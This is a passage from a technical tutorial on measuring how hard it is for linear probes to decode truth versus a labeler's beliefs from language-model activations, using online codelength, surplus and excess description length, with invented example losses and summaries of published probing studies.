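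Once the last block has arrived, the receiver can train a final probe on all the labels without any further message. As Marty and colleagues put it, the code has described the data and the predictor together. Subtracting the labels' code length under that final probe from the total code length gives an estimate of the number of bits needed to learn the probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) starts from this estimate.

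### An example with invented losses

Suppose an experimenter has 1,600 questions with balanced truth and belief labels, and sends the first 100 labels of each kind using 1 bit per label. The losses below are invented.

| Labels sent | Training labels | Truth, bits per label | Truth, total bits | Belief, bits per label | Belief, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
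| 101–200 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.40 | 160 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.35 | 280 | 0.15 | 120 |
| All 1,600 | | | 710 | | 655 |

The belief labels take 55 fewer bits than the truth labels, a difference of about 8 percent. They take 105 more bits in the three middle blocks but 160 fewer in the last, so which kind takes fewer bits in total depends on how many labels there are. An experimenter who tested only the last pair of probes would see losses of 0.35 for truth and 0.15 for belief, and might conclude that belief takes less than half as many bits to decode.

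The activations might contain equally complete information about both labels. Blier and Ollivier explain that, on average, no code can save more bits than the *mutual information* between labels and inputs, which is how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the labels. If the correct answer and the labeler's answer both follow from the question by fixed rules, and the activation preserves the whole question, the mutual information is a full bit per label for each. Someone who knew both rules could reconstruct all the labels from the activations alone. Any difference in codelength then reflects a difference in how hard the two rules are to learn with the chosen form of probe and training procedure.

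In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) made images by overlaying three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 of these images, networks that received only the red channel classified new images about as well as networks that also received one or both of the other channels. But the online code was about 430 bits shorter with the red channel alone. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the extra channels. A probe on a whole activation likewise has to learn which of several thousand numbers to ignore.

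### Real and arbitrary parts of speech

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its lowest layer, layer 0, gives a word the same activation wherever it appears, while activations in layers 1 and 2 also depend on the surrounding words. The main task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, and the training set contained about 950,000 labeled words. The comparison task used control labels, where each distinct word was given one random tag that it kept in every sentence. The probe was a small network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each.

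| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy, percent | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Part of speech | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary control tags than on the real ones, probably because a word like "run" has the same activation as a noun and as a verb. This limits how accurate any probe can be on the real tags, whereas a word's control tag never changes. But the online code for the control tags was 75 percent longer than for the real tags. A probe that has memorized the control tags of a thousand words still can't predict the tag of a new word. Real tags are easier to predict for new words because similar words often have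 the same part of speech.

Given enough labels, a probe for a labeler's beliefs could memorize what the labeler thinks about each city and become more accurate than the truth probe. Comparing accuracy would then make the beliefs look easier to decode than truth, but codelength would also count the bits needed to memorize the labels.

The variational code led to the same conclusion and also produced much smaller probes for the real tags than for the control tags. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. At layer 0 of the language model, training kept 33 and 49 of these neurons for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags. At layer 2, it kept 75 and 41 for the real tags and 308 and 481 for the control tags. Earlier researchers had chosen probe sizes by hand to widen the gap in accuracy between real and control labels, known as *selectivity*. Voita and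 Titov argue that this measured the same effort indirectly.

They also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers and widths from 50 to 1,000 neurons. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of the ten settings, while both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. The online code was always between 163 and 173 kilobits for the real tags. For the control tags it ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, and was longest with the narrowest probes. The size of the difference therefore depended on the probe. The online code for the control tags was 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags with one probe and 2.7 times as long with another. A similar ratio for truth and belief would be hard to interpret without knowing which probe produced it.

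Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 percent and layer 2 scored 97.31 percent. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38 percent and layer 2 scored 97.48 percent. The two layers' codelengths remained clearly different across all five seeds.

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the probe's accuracy at layer 1 was only slightly higher with the trained model (97.8 percent) than with the random one (95.7 percent), but the online code was much shorter, at 192 kilobits compared with 294. The random model's activations still contained most of the information about the tags, but the probe needed far more labels to use it.

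### When the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov conclude that the two codes agree, which holds for large differences but less consistently for small ones. When the task was to label names as people, places and so on, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code was slightly longer (27 against 26). When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code at layer 2 was shorter for the trained model than for the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was longer (56.8 against 54.3). A difference of a few percent between truth and belief, such as the one in the invented example, could reverse from one code to the other.

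Blier and Ollivier found a much larger discrepancy between variational and online codes on images. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199 kilobits without a model. Their best variational code took 22.2 kilobits and their best online code took 4.1. For 50,000 small photographs, the corresponding figures were 166, 89.0 and 45.3 kilobits. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the discrepancy. Each code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so a long variational code may mean that the bell curves fit poorly rather than that the labels were hard to decode.

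Statistical theory doesn't settle which code to trust. For well-behaved models with *d* parameters and plenty of data, several universal codes approach the same length, which is the minimum number of bits the labels require plus (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits. With 4,097 parameters and 1,600 labels, the second term alone is about 21,800 bits, more than 13 times the number needed to send the labels without a probe. The formula assumes far more labels than parameters, but probing experiments often have fewer labels than parameters.

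The online code is the better default for comparing truth with belief because it uses an ordinary probe and ordinary training. The variational code is useful for checking the online code's results and for seeing how much of the probe remains after pruning.

### Recent uses

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the online code to measure how easily a probe could decode a person's gender from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Their data were almost 400,000 short biographies. Gender became harder to decode through much of each network, until the trained network allowed less compression than an untrained one with the same architecture. It then became easier again, and the final layer allowed the most compression. Some methods for removing gender bias made the models' output less biased but gender easier to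 decode from their activations. A model's answers alone are therefore not a safe basis for inferring which label is easier to decode.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, studied a choice somewhat like the one between truth and belief. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that puts the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. A model could answer from the passage or from memory, and they used the online code to measure how well a probe could predict which it had done. They chose the online code partly because their other measure, mutual information, doesn't account for complexity and is prone to overfitting. But the probe's inputs were scores for how much each word had influenced the answer, not activations, so the results are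 about methods of explanation, not what the models represent.

Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, applied the online code to models that inflect words. They report a *compression score*, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the online codelength. In the invented example, it would be 2.25 for truth and 2.44 for belief. When they shuffled the labels, every score was below 1, so the probe made the message longer.

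A probe should save almost no bits on shuffled labels. Blier and Ollivier prove that if *n* balanced yes-or-no labels are independent coin flips, the chance that any code fixed in advance saves more than δ + 1 bits is at most 2^(−δ). For 1,600 labels, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand. An experimenter whose probe compresses shuffled labels by 50 bits should look for a leak, such as a copy of the same question in two blocks. If the control labels are instead fixed for each city, a probe can legitimately compress them once cities start to repeat.

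### Choosing the blocks

Voita and Titov placed their cut points at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 percent of the dataset and roughly doubled the percentage at each later step. This gives a first block of 950 labels in a dataset of 950,000 but would give only one or two in a dataset of 1,600, so a small dataset needs a first block of fixed size. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used nine blocks. They sent the first 64 labels without a model and made each later cut point a constant multiple of the one before. For 1,600 labels, the cut points would be at about 64, 96, 143, 214, 320, 478, 715, 1,070 and 1,600.

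Large blocks add the most bits for labels whose loss is falling quickly. In the invented example, belief labels 401 to 800 each take 0.45 bits to encode, although the loss drops to 0.15 by the end of that block. Suppose the experimenter also retrained both probes at 600 labels, and the losses there were 0.30 for belief and 0.375 for truth. Labels 601 to 800 would then take 30 fewer bits for belief but only 5 fewer for truth, and the gap between the totals would grow from 55 bits to 80. Both kinds of label need the same cut points, but that doesn't stop block size from affecting the gap. It's worth adding cut points until the gap stops changing.

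Retraining a large network from scratch at every cut point is too slow. Bornschein and colleagues instead kept updating one network while mixing in earlier examples, which gave shorter codes than retraining at most computing budgets. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses this technique to probe a model of time series. Linear probes train quickly enough that an experimenter can retrain them from scratch at each cut point. Retraining from scratch also avoids a problem that Bornschein and colleagues suspect in their results, that a network already trained on some of the data may end up worse than one trained on all of it from the start.

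### Overconfident probes

Early blocks have few labels, and an activation has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any 100 labels perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, its confidence keeps growing during training. Confident mistakes add many bits to the description length. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time but always 99.9 percent confident needs 1.00 bits per label, no better than guessing. At 90 percent confidence, the same answers would need 0.47 bits per label.

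A probability of exactly zero is even worse, because a label given that probability takes infinitely many bits. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) avoid this problem in a coin-flip example by estimating the chance of heads after *m* flips with *m*₁ heads as (*m*₁ + ½)/(*m* + 1) instead of *m*₁/*m*. If the first three flips are heads, a tail on the fourth then takes 3 bits instead of infinitely many. Penalizing the squares of a probe's weights has a similar effect, because it keeps the probe's probabilities away from 0 and 1.

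The right strength for this penalty depends on the number of labels, so the experimenter should choose it again at each cut point. Perez and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the labels already sent and picked the settings that did best on them. The receiver has the same labels and can make the same choice, so this adds nothing to the description length. When only 100 labels have been sent, however, the 10 set aside are too few to choose settings well, and rotating which labels are set aside is more reliable.

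Perez and colleagues also describe trying several kinds of model on the next block and using the best, provided the sender tells the receiver which one it was. Identifying one of *M* options takes log₂ *M* bits per block. With four penalty strengths and the four blocks that use a probe in the invented example, this adds 8 bits. The probes for truth and belief should have the same options, but they needn't use the same one, since a penalty that suits one probe may work poorly for the other.

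*Temperature scaling* corrects the remaining overconfidence. It multiplies the probe's score by a single number before converting it to a probability, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for the early stages, when overfitting can be severe. When Bornschein and colleagues retrained in blocks, they fitted the number on a tenth of the available labels. When they updated continuously, they used each new batch first to measure the loss, then to adjust the number, and then to train the network. On three sets of photographs, temperature scaling shortened the code by about 2 to 3 percent, which is modest but still a sizable fraction of an 8 percent difference between truth and belief.

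A probe's total includes its high early losses even if the probe later recovers. When Blier and Ollivier trained a large network on photographs, its loss fell below that of guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its total didn't fall below the total for guessing until 5,000. They reduced this lag by switching between models, or between copies of the same model that had stopped training at different times. Reporting the loss in every block, as in the table of invented losses, shows whether high early losses account for a difference in totals.

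The receiver has all the activations from the start, so an experimenter may use all of them to rescale the inputs or reduce their dimension, as long as this doesn't use unsent labels. The experimenter may also give rare labels more weight during training, but the losses added to the total must be unweighted, because a sum of weighted losses is not a message length.

### Orderings and intervals

The total depends on which questions come first. Perez and colleagues averaged over five random seeds and reported standard errors. A comparison of the truth and belief labels should use the same question order for both in each shuffle. An order that starts with unusual questions is then likely to increase both totals, so the difference between them will vary less than either total.

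Suppose five shuffles of the invented dataset gave these totals:

| Shuffle | Truth, bits | Belief, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 640 | 50 |
| 2 | 735 | 677 | 58 |
| 3 | 702 | 651 | 51 |
| 4 | 748 | 690 | 58 |
| 5 | 675 | 617 | 58 |
| Mean | 710 | 655 | 55 |

If we treat the two columns as unrelated, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 11 to 99 bits. Using the paired differences narrows it to about 50 to 60 bits.

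But this interval covers only the effect of reordering the same 1,600 questions, and another 1,600 might give a different answer. To estimate roughly how different, the experimenter can average each question's code lengths over the shuffles and subtract the average for belief from the average for truth. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 bit, their sum has a standard error of √1,600, or 40 bits. The interval then runs from about −23 to 133 bits, which includes zero. So even if belief had the shorter total code length in all five shuffles, that would not establish that it does for questions of this kind in general.

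The usual bootstrap, which draws questions from the same set with replacement, doesn't work for the online code because duplicate questions would shorten the code. It is best to repeat the whole measurement on separate sets of questions, which also captures the effect of training the probes on different examples. Before any balancing, the quirky addition dataset could supply 240 separate sets of 1,600 questions.

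## Counting the labels a probe needs

In the invented example, truth has a shorter code than belief for 800 labels (430 bits against 535), but belief has the shorter code for 1,600. The order switches at about 1,325 labels, although the model and its activations stay the same. An experimenter can avoid this dependence on dataset size by choosing a target loss and counting the labels the probe needs to reach it, though the count then depends on the target chosen.

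### Several readings of one curve

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's loss on new questions against the number of labels used to train it. Each point on this *loss-data curve* is the average loss over many random training sets of the same size. The table below gives the invented curves, assuming that neither loss changes after 800 labels.

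| Labels | Truth, loss after training on them | Belief, loss after training on them | Truth, bits to send them | Belief, bits to send them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 170 | 195 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 270 | 355 |
| 800 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 430 | 535 |
| 1,600 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 710 | 655 |

Researchers usually compare probes by their accuracy or loss at a fixed number of labels, which is the height of the learning curve at one point. The truth probe does better after 200 labels and the belief probe after 800. Codelength is the area under the loss curve up to a fixed number of labels, so it can rank the probes differently from loss at the same number of labels. After 800 labels, the belief probe has the lower loss, but the belief labels have taken more bits to send. Mutual information depends on the loss that a sufficiently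 flexible probe approaches with unlimited labels, regardless of how many it needs to get close.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a tolerance for the probe's loss instead, and counting the labels the probe needs to reach it. At a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the probe needs 200 labels for truth and 400 for belief. At 0.2 bits, it needs 800 for belief and never reaches the tolerance for truth.

### The parity example

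Whitney and colleagues illustrate their objection to fixed sizes with an example. Each input is a string of *d* random bits, and a secret rule picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One representation of the input is a copy of the label that is wrong with some fixed probability, and the other is the raw string.

Suppose *d* is 100 and the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time. A probe on the noisy copy reaches 90 percent accuracy almost immediately and never improves. For a probe on the raw string, each label provides one linear equation about which positions matter. With 50 equations in 100 unknowns, it can only guess on nearly every new string. Once it has 100 independent equations, which takes only a few more than 100 random strings, it can solve for the rule and make no more mistakes. The probe on the noisy copy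 is therefore more accurate at 50 labels, but less accurate at 150.

The order by codelength also switches, but at a larger number of labels. The noisy copy takes H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, for every label. The raw string takes 1 bit for each independent equation and no bits after that, so its total stops at 100 bits. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code up to about 213 labels, after which the raw string does.

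The same thing can happen when a probe is trained on a labeler's beliefs. If the labeler is right on 90 percent of the questions, the true labels differ from the belief labels on the other 10 percent. A probe that learns the truth quickly might have a loss near 0.47 bits per label until it has seen enough of the labeler's mistakes to learn what they have in common. A small dataset would then show only how easily the probe learns the truth, even though the experimenter trained it on belief labels.

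The ranking of representations also changes with the number of labels on real data. With 60 labeled images of handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues got the shortest code from a compressed representation with only eight numbers per image. With 31,936 images, the code from that representation was more than twice as long as the code from features of a network trained on photographs.

### Tolerance and surplus

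Let *L*(*n*) be the expected loss on new questions after training on *n* labels. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of labels that brings this loss down to the tolerance ε:

*N*(ε) = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ ε }.

*Surplus description length* counts bits instead of labels. It is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε:

*S*(ε) = Σ over *n* from 0 to ∞ of max(0, *L*(*n*) − ε).

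Surplus description length measures how many more bits the sender sends than if both sides had started with a probe whose loss was already ε. In the invented example, a tolerance ε of 0.5 bits gives a surplus of 70 bits for truth and 155 for belief. At 0.2 bits, the surplus for belief is 375 bits. The surplus for truth reaches 390 bits by the 1,600th label and is still growing by 0.15 bits per label, so 390 is only a lower bound. Reporting a lower bound is an advantage over accuracy and codelength, which produce a ranking even when neither probe has learned the task.

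Whitney and colleagues applied these measures to the part-of-speech task on ELMo that Voita and Titov had used. They set the tolerance at 0.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The codelengths and surpluses below are also in nats.

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Labels needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 474,838 | more than 40,883 |
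| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 | 7,070 |

Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with the full dataset. Layers 1 and 2 ended with almost the same loss (0.08 and 0.09 nats), but layer 2 needed about twice as many labels to reach the tolerance.

These measures no longer depend on the size of the dataset, but how they rank truth and belief can depend on the tolerance. If the invented curves run smoothly between the points in the table, they cross at a loss of roughly 0.4 bits, so truth needs fewer labels than belief at tolerances above that and more at tolerances below it. The two measures can also rank truth and belief differently at the same tolerance. Suppose, as before, that the experimenter retrains at 600 labels and finds losses of 0.375 for truth and 0.30 for belief. With a tolerance of 0.35 bits, belief needs 600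 labels and truth needs 800, yet the surplus is 235 bits for belief and only 145 for truth. This is because the belief probe is much worse for the first 400 labels and then improves quickly, while the truth probe gets close to the tolerance early but needs many more labels to cover the last few hundredths of a bit.

### Choosing the tolerance and finding the crossing

For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs with all the labels and using its held-out loss as the tolerance, which ensures that the tolerance is achievable. For a practical system, they would base the tolerance on the system's requirements. They also allow accuracy in place of loss.

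Neither suggestion settles which tolerance to use when comparing two kinds of label. Separate large models for truth and belief would produce two tolerances, and a loss of 0.1 bits is harder for a probe to reach than a loss of 0.4. A common tolerance is fairer when both kinds of label split evenly, but it has to be achievable for both. The labeler's random slips set a minimum loss on the belief labels, and if the tolerance is below that minimum, no number of labels will be enough, for a reason unrelated to the model. Since the ranking of truth and belief can change with the tolerance, it is best to report the number of labels at several tolerances, along with the curves.

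To estimate the curves, Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with four or eight random draws at each size. For the language task, they then tried ten more sizes within the interval where the loss first fell below the tolerance. The number of labels needed is hard to estimate where the curve is nearly flat. With 2,000 test questions whose losses have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average loss has a standard error of about 0.02 bits. The invented truth curve falls by only 0.05 bits between 400 and 800 labels, so an error of that size moves the point where the curve crosses the tolerance by about 180 labels. Surplus description length is less sensitive to this error, because labels whose loss is barely above the tolerance add little to it.

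Both estimates assume that more labels never increase the expected loss. An overconfident probe can violate this assumption when there are few labels, which is another reason to choose the weight penalty separately for each number of labels.

### Excess description length

The best achievable loss is usually unknown, and an experimenter may not want to pick a tolerance at all. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues, subtracts the loss that training actually achieved:

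EDL = *L*(online) − *n* · *L*(test),

where *L*(test) is the final model's loss per label on new questions. The first term is what the labels cost to send while the model was learning. The second is what *n* new labels would cost with the model that learning produced. The difference, *excess description length*, estimates how much the model learned from the labels that also helps on new questions.

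For the invented curves, it comes to the following.

| Labels | Truth, excess bits | Truth, per label | Belief, excess bits | Belief, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 35 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 110 | 0.28 | 175 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 150 | 0.19 | 415 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 | 150 | 0.09 | 415 | 0.26 |

At 1,600 labels, belief has the shorter total code, but the belief probe has learned 415 bits and the truth probe only 150. The other 560 bits of the truth code encode labels that the truth probe still can't predict. Excess description length is therefore a better measure than the total of how complicated a function each probe had to learn. It should be reported with the final loss, because a probe that learns nothing has an excess of zero even though its label isn't easy to decode.

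Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess can't be larger than the surplus measured against the best achievable loss, and that the two are equal when training reaches that loss. They also prove that the excess isn't negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. A model trained far past the point of overfitting can have a negative excess. The excess also depends on the training procedure, so a comparison of truth and belief should use the same procedure for both. For example, a high learning rate might lower the final loss but make the early predictions worse.

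The second term uses the loss on new questions because a probe can memorize its training labels. Suppose each of 1,600 labels is a fair coin flip, so sending them takes about 1,600 bits. A large enough probe can memorize all of them and bring its training loss to zero. If we subtracted the training loss, we would conclude that the probe had learned 1,600 bits. But its loss on new coin flips is still at least 1 bit each, so subtracting that loss gives an excess of about zero, or below zero if memorizing has made the probe overconfident.

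### What a single label can teach

The same paper uses several small models of learning to explain how the number of labels relates to the number of bits. In one, a learner starts with *m* equally likely rules, and a single example eliminates all but one. Suppose there are 1,024 rules and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question. The answer "yes" then identifies the rule, which gives the learner 10 bits of information. Sending that answer also takes 10 bits, because the learner gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024. The answer "no" is far more likely but would eliminate only one rule.

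Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even when the label's entropy is small. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit about the rule on average. A probe that has to find one of 1,024 equally plausible directions in the activations therefore needs at least ten labels on average, however clearly the model represents the answer.

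In one of the other small models, learning a rule that applies to only a fraction of the questions lowers the average loss in proportion to that fraction. If a labeler's misconception affects 2 percent of questions, and learning it saves 1 bit on each of them, the saving is 0.02 bits per label, or 32 bits over 1,600 labels. Balancing the sample so that half of it consists of disagreements makes this saving much larger.

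The second is the coupon collector's problem. A learner has to see at least one example of each of *k* separate concepts, which arrive at random. With 50 concepts, this takes about 225 examples on average, because most of the later ones repeat concepts already seen. A probe would face this problem if the labeler had a separate misconception about each American state. It would not need to collect separate examples in this way for Bob, the quirky persona who raises the first digit of every sum, because every example of his mistake illustrates the same rule.

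### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length to study *fine-tuning*, which continues a language model's training on new examples. Fine-tuning can *elicit* an ability that the model already has but doesn't display, or *teach* it a new one. The two cases may match in performance both before and after fine-tuning, but Donoway and colleagues predict different patterns in the excess per example. With elicitation, it should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the model learns from the first few examples which of its abilities to use, and later examples add little. With teaching, it may rise at first, while the model is putting together pieces that help only in combination.

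A companion paper reports experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. One experiment tested whether prior knowledge causes the difference between teaching and elicitation. Training a model on multiplication beforehand made a task that had looked like teaching look like elicitation, and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess fell to nearly zero.

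*Bits That Count*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports similar results across several model families and sizes on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The paper also uses excess description length to predict when methods that adjust few parameters, such as LoRA, will do worse than methods that adjust all of them.

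A related measure is the number of parameters that need to be trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Randomly chosen parameters are unlikely to be the ones best suited to the task, so these results suggest that very small changes can bring out what a model already knows.

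All of these experiments changed the language model, whereas a probe reads activations from a frozen one. The formulas apply to both, because they require only a learner that makes a prediction before receiving each label. The experiments' numbers are harder to apply to probes, because a fine-tuned model may start out close to the right answer, and one training example can contain many tokens of text. A probe usually starts from weights that ignore the activation, so it needs labels to find even a quantity that the model represents perfectly, and it gets at most 1 bit of entropy from each yes-or-no label.

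Donoway and colleagues report that adjusting a small number of parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per adjusted parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters trained on 1,600 balanced labels can have an expected excess of at most about 1,600 bits, or 0.39 bits per parameter, if it never does worse than guessing. With this many labels, the probe couldn't reach the threshold for teaching, whatever the labels were.

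Comparing how the excess per label changes for truth and for belief may be more useful. In the invented example, the excess for truth is highest at 200 labels and then falls, while the excess for belief rises until 800. This would fit a model that represents the truth in a form the probe can use directly, but not the labeler's answer, which the probe has to compute. The pattern is weak evidence on its own, because an unsuitable penalty on the probe's weights could also make the belief probe improve slowly at first. Running the same probe on an untrained network, or on a model before and after fine-tuning on the labeler's answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

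### How many examples probes have needed

Some probes need few labels. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained linear truth probes on several datasets together. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, which the paper attributes to the simplicity of linear probes. However, the probes were trained on more than ten examples in total, and the variety of datasets may have mattered more than the number of examples from each.

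Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, examined this possibility with three kinds of probe, which detect whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The probes read activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and were trained on sets of 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws at each size. The fourteen test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. Checkervarty repeated most of the learning curves with three smaller models.

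Checkervarty fitted an S-shaped curve to the AUROC in each case and recorded the *half-gain size*, the number of examples at which the probe reaches half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high stakes and for harm, and 164 for instruction following. The test set, mainly which of the three concepts it belonged to, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The model that wrote the conversations, the model being probed and the amount of detail in the writing prompt together accounted for less than 10 percent.

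To find out why instruction following needed so much more data, Checkervarty divided the training conversations by the test set they resembled. One kind of instruction failure is refusing a harmless request, and another is answering an earlier question again instead of the latest one. The table gives medians for conversations written by language models, then for real conversations.

| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of improvement without the matching kind |
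|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7; 12 | 8; 16 | 95%; 95% |
| Harm | 7; 9 | 18; 20 | 90%; 76% |
| Instruction following | 11; 17 | 117; 75 | 67%; 51% |

Probes for instruction following needed only slightly more training examples than probes for the other concepts when the examples matched the test set. But examples of one kind of instruction failure did little to help a probe detect another kind, so most of a mixed training set was of little use for any particular test. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer explains 79 percent of the gap in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale) for the written conversations and 66 percent for the real ones.

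The geometry of the activations did not predict this. For each of the three concepts, Checkervarty computed the direction that separates positive from negative examples in each kind of conversation, and these directions were close to perpendicular to one another. Yet probes transferred almost completely between kinds of high-stakes conversation. None of 118 properties of the test sets predicted the half-gain size better than the concept did.

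A simple test of transfer was more informative. Train a probe on one kind of example, measure its AUROC on the other kinds, and call the result *T*. With *K* kinds, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed set needs

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as a set of the matching kind. If transfer is perfect, *T* is 1 and so is *R*. If the probe is at chance on other kinds, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, and for 8 of 13 with written ones.

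Suppose an experimenter runs this test on a dataset covering five topics, and a probe trained on one topic has an average AUROC of 0.9 on the others for truth and 0.6 for belief. The formula gives 1.8 for truth and 4.2 for belief. If the two were equally easy to learn within each topic, belief would need more than twice as many labels as truth in the mixed dataset, but the same number on a single topic. The pattern might reverse for a labeler whose errors follow one rule across all topics, so the range of topics needs as much care as the number of labels.

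However, half-gain size is a poor substitute for ε sample complexity because each probe is measured against its own final performance. A probe that quickly improves from 0.50 to 0.60 and then stops has a small half-gain size. The fits are also imprecise. For a third of the curves that showed any improvement, the 95 percent interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. Adding examples did not always help. With instruction-following data that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a general prompt, average AUROC rose to 0.778 at 80 examples, then fell to 0.712 at 590. The training conversations came from a different source than the test conversations, so the usual reason to expect steady improvement did not apply.

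The total number of labels also doesn't show how many are informative. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied probes with only 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and the other was to detect dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the honesty task, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when not under pressure to lie, so that the probe would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

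Adding negative examples to balanced training sets, up to 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. On spam text messages, which differed from the training emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with few positives, and the probes caught slightly fewer spam messages at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

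They also had a language model write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real emails, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. Probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, with some exceptions.

Only the labeler's mistakes distinguish the labeler's beliefs from the truth, and a labeler who is wrong on 1 percent of questions makes about 16 mistakes in 1,600 labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a probe may sometimes learn to recognize such rare cases from a handful of examples. But they measured AUROC, and reaching a low loss in bits may take more examples. An experimenter using the original mix of questions should therefore report the number of labeler mistakes in the training set as well as the total number of labels.

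## Varying the size of the probe

Codelengths and label counts both depend on the form of the probe, which the experimenter chooses beforehand. In a *capacity sweep*, the experimenter keeps the activations, questions and number of labels fixed, trains probes of increasing complexity on the truth labels and on the belief labels, and plots each probe's loss on new questions against its complexity. The two curves show how complex a probe must be to decode each kind of label.

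### From class means to hidden layers

The simplest probe is a direction δ, the difference between the average activation of the "yes" examples and that of the "no" examples. The score for a new activation *x* is δ·*x*. To compute a loss, the experimenter also has to fit a scale and an offset that turn the score into a probability.

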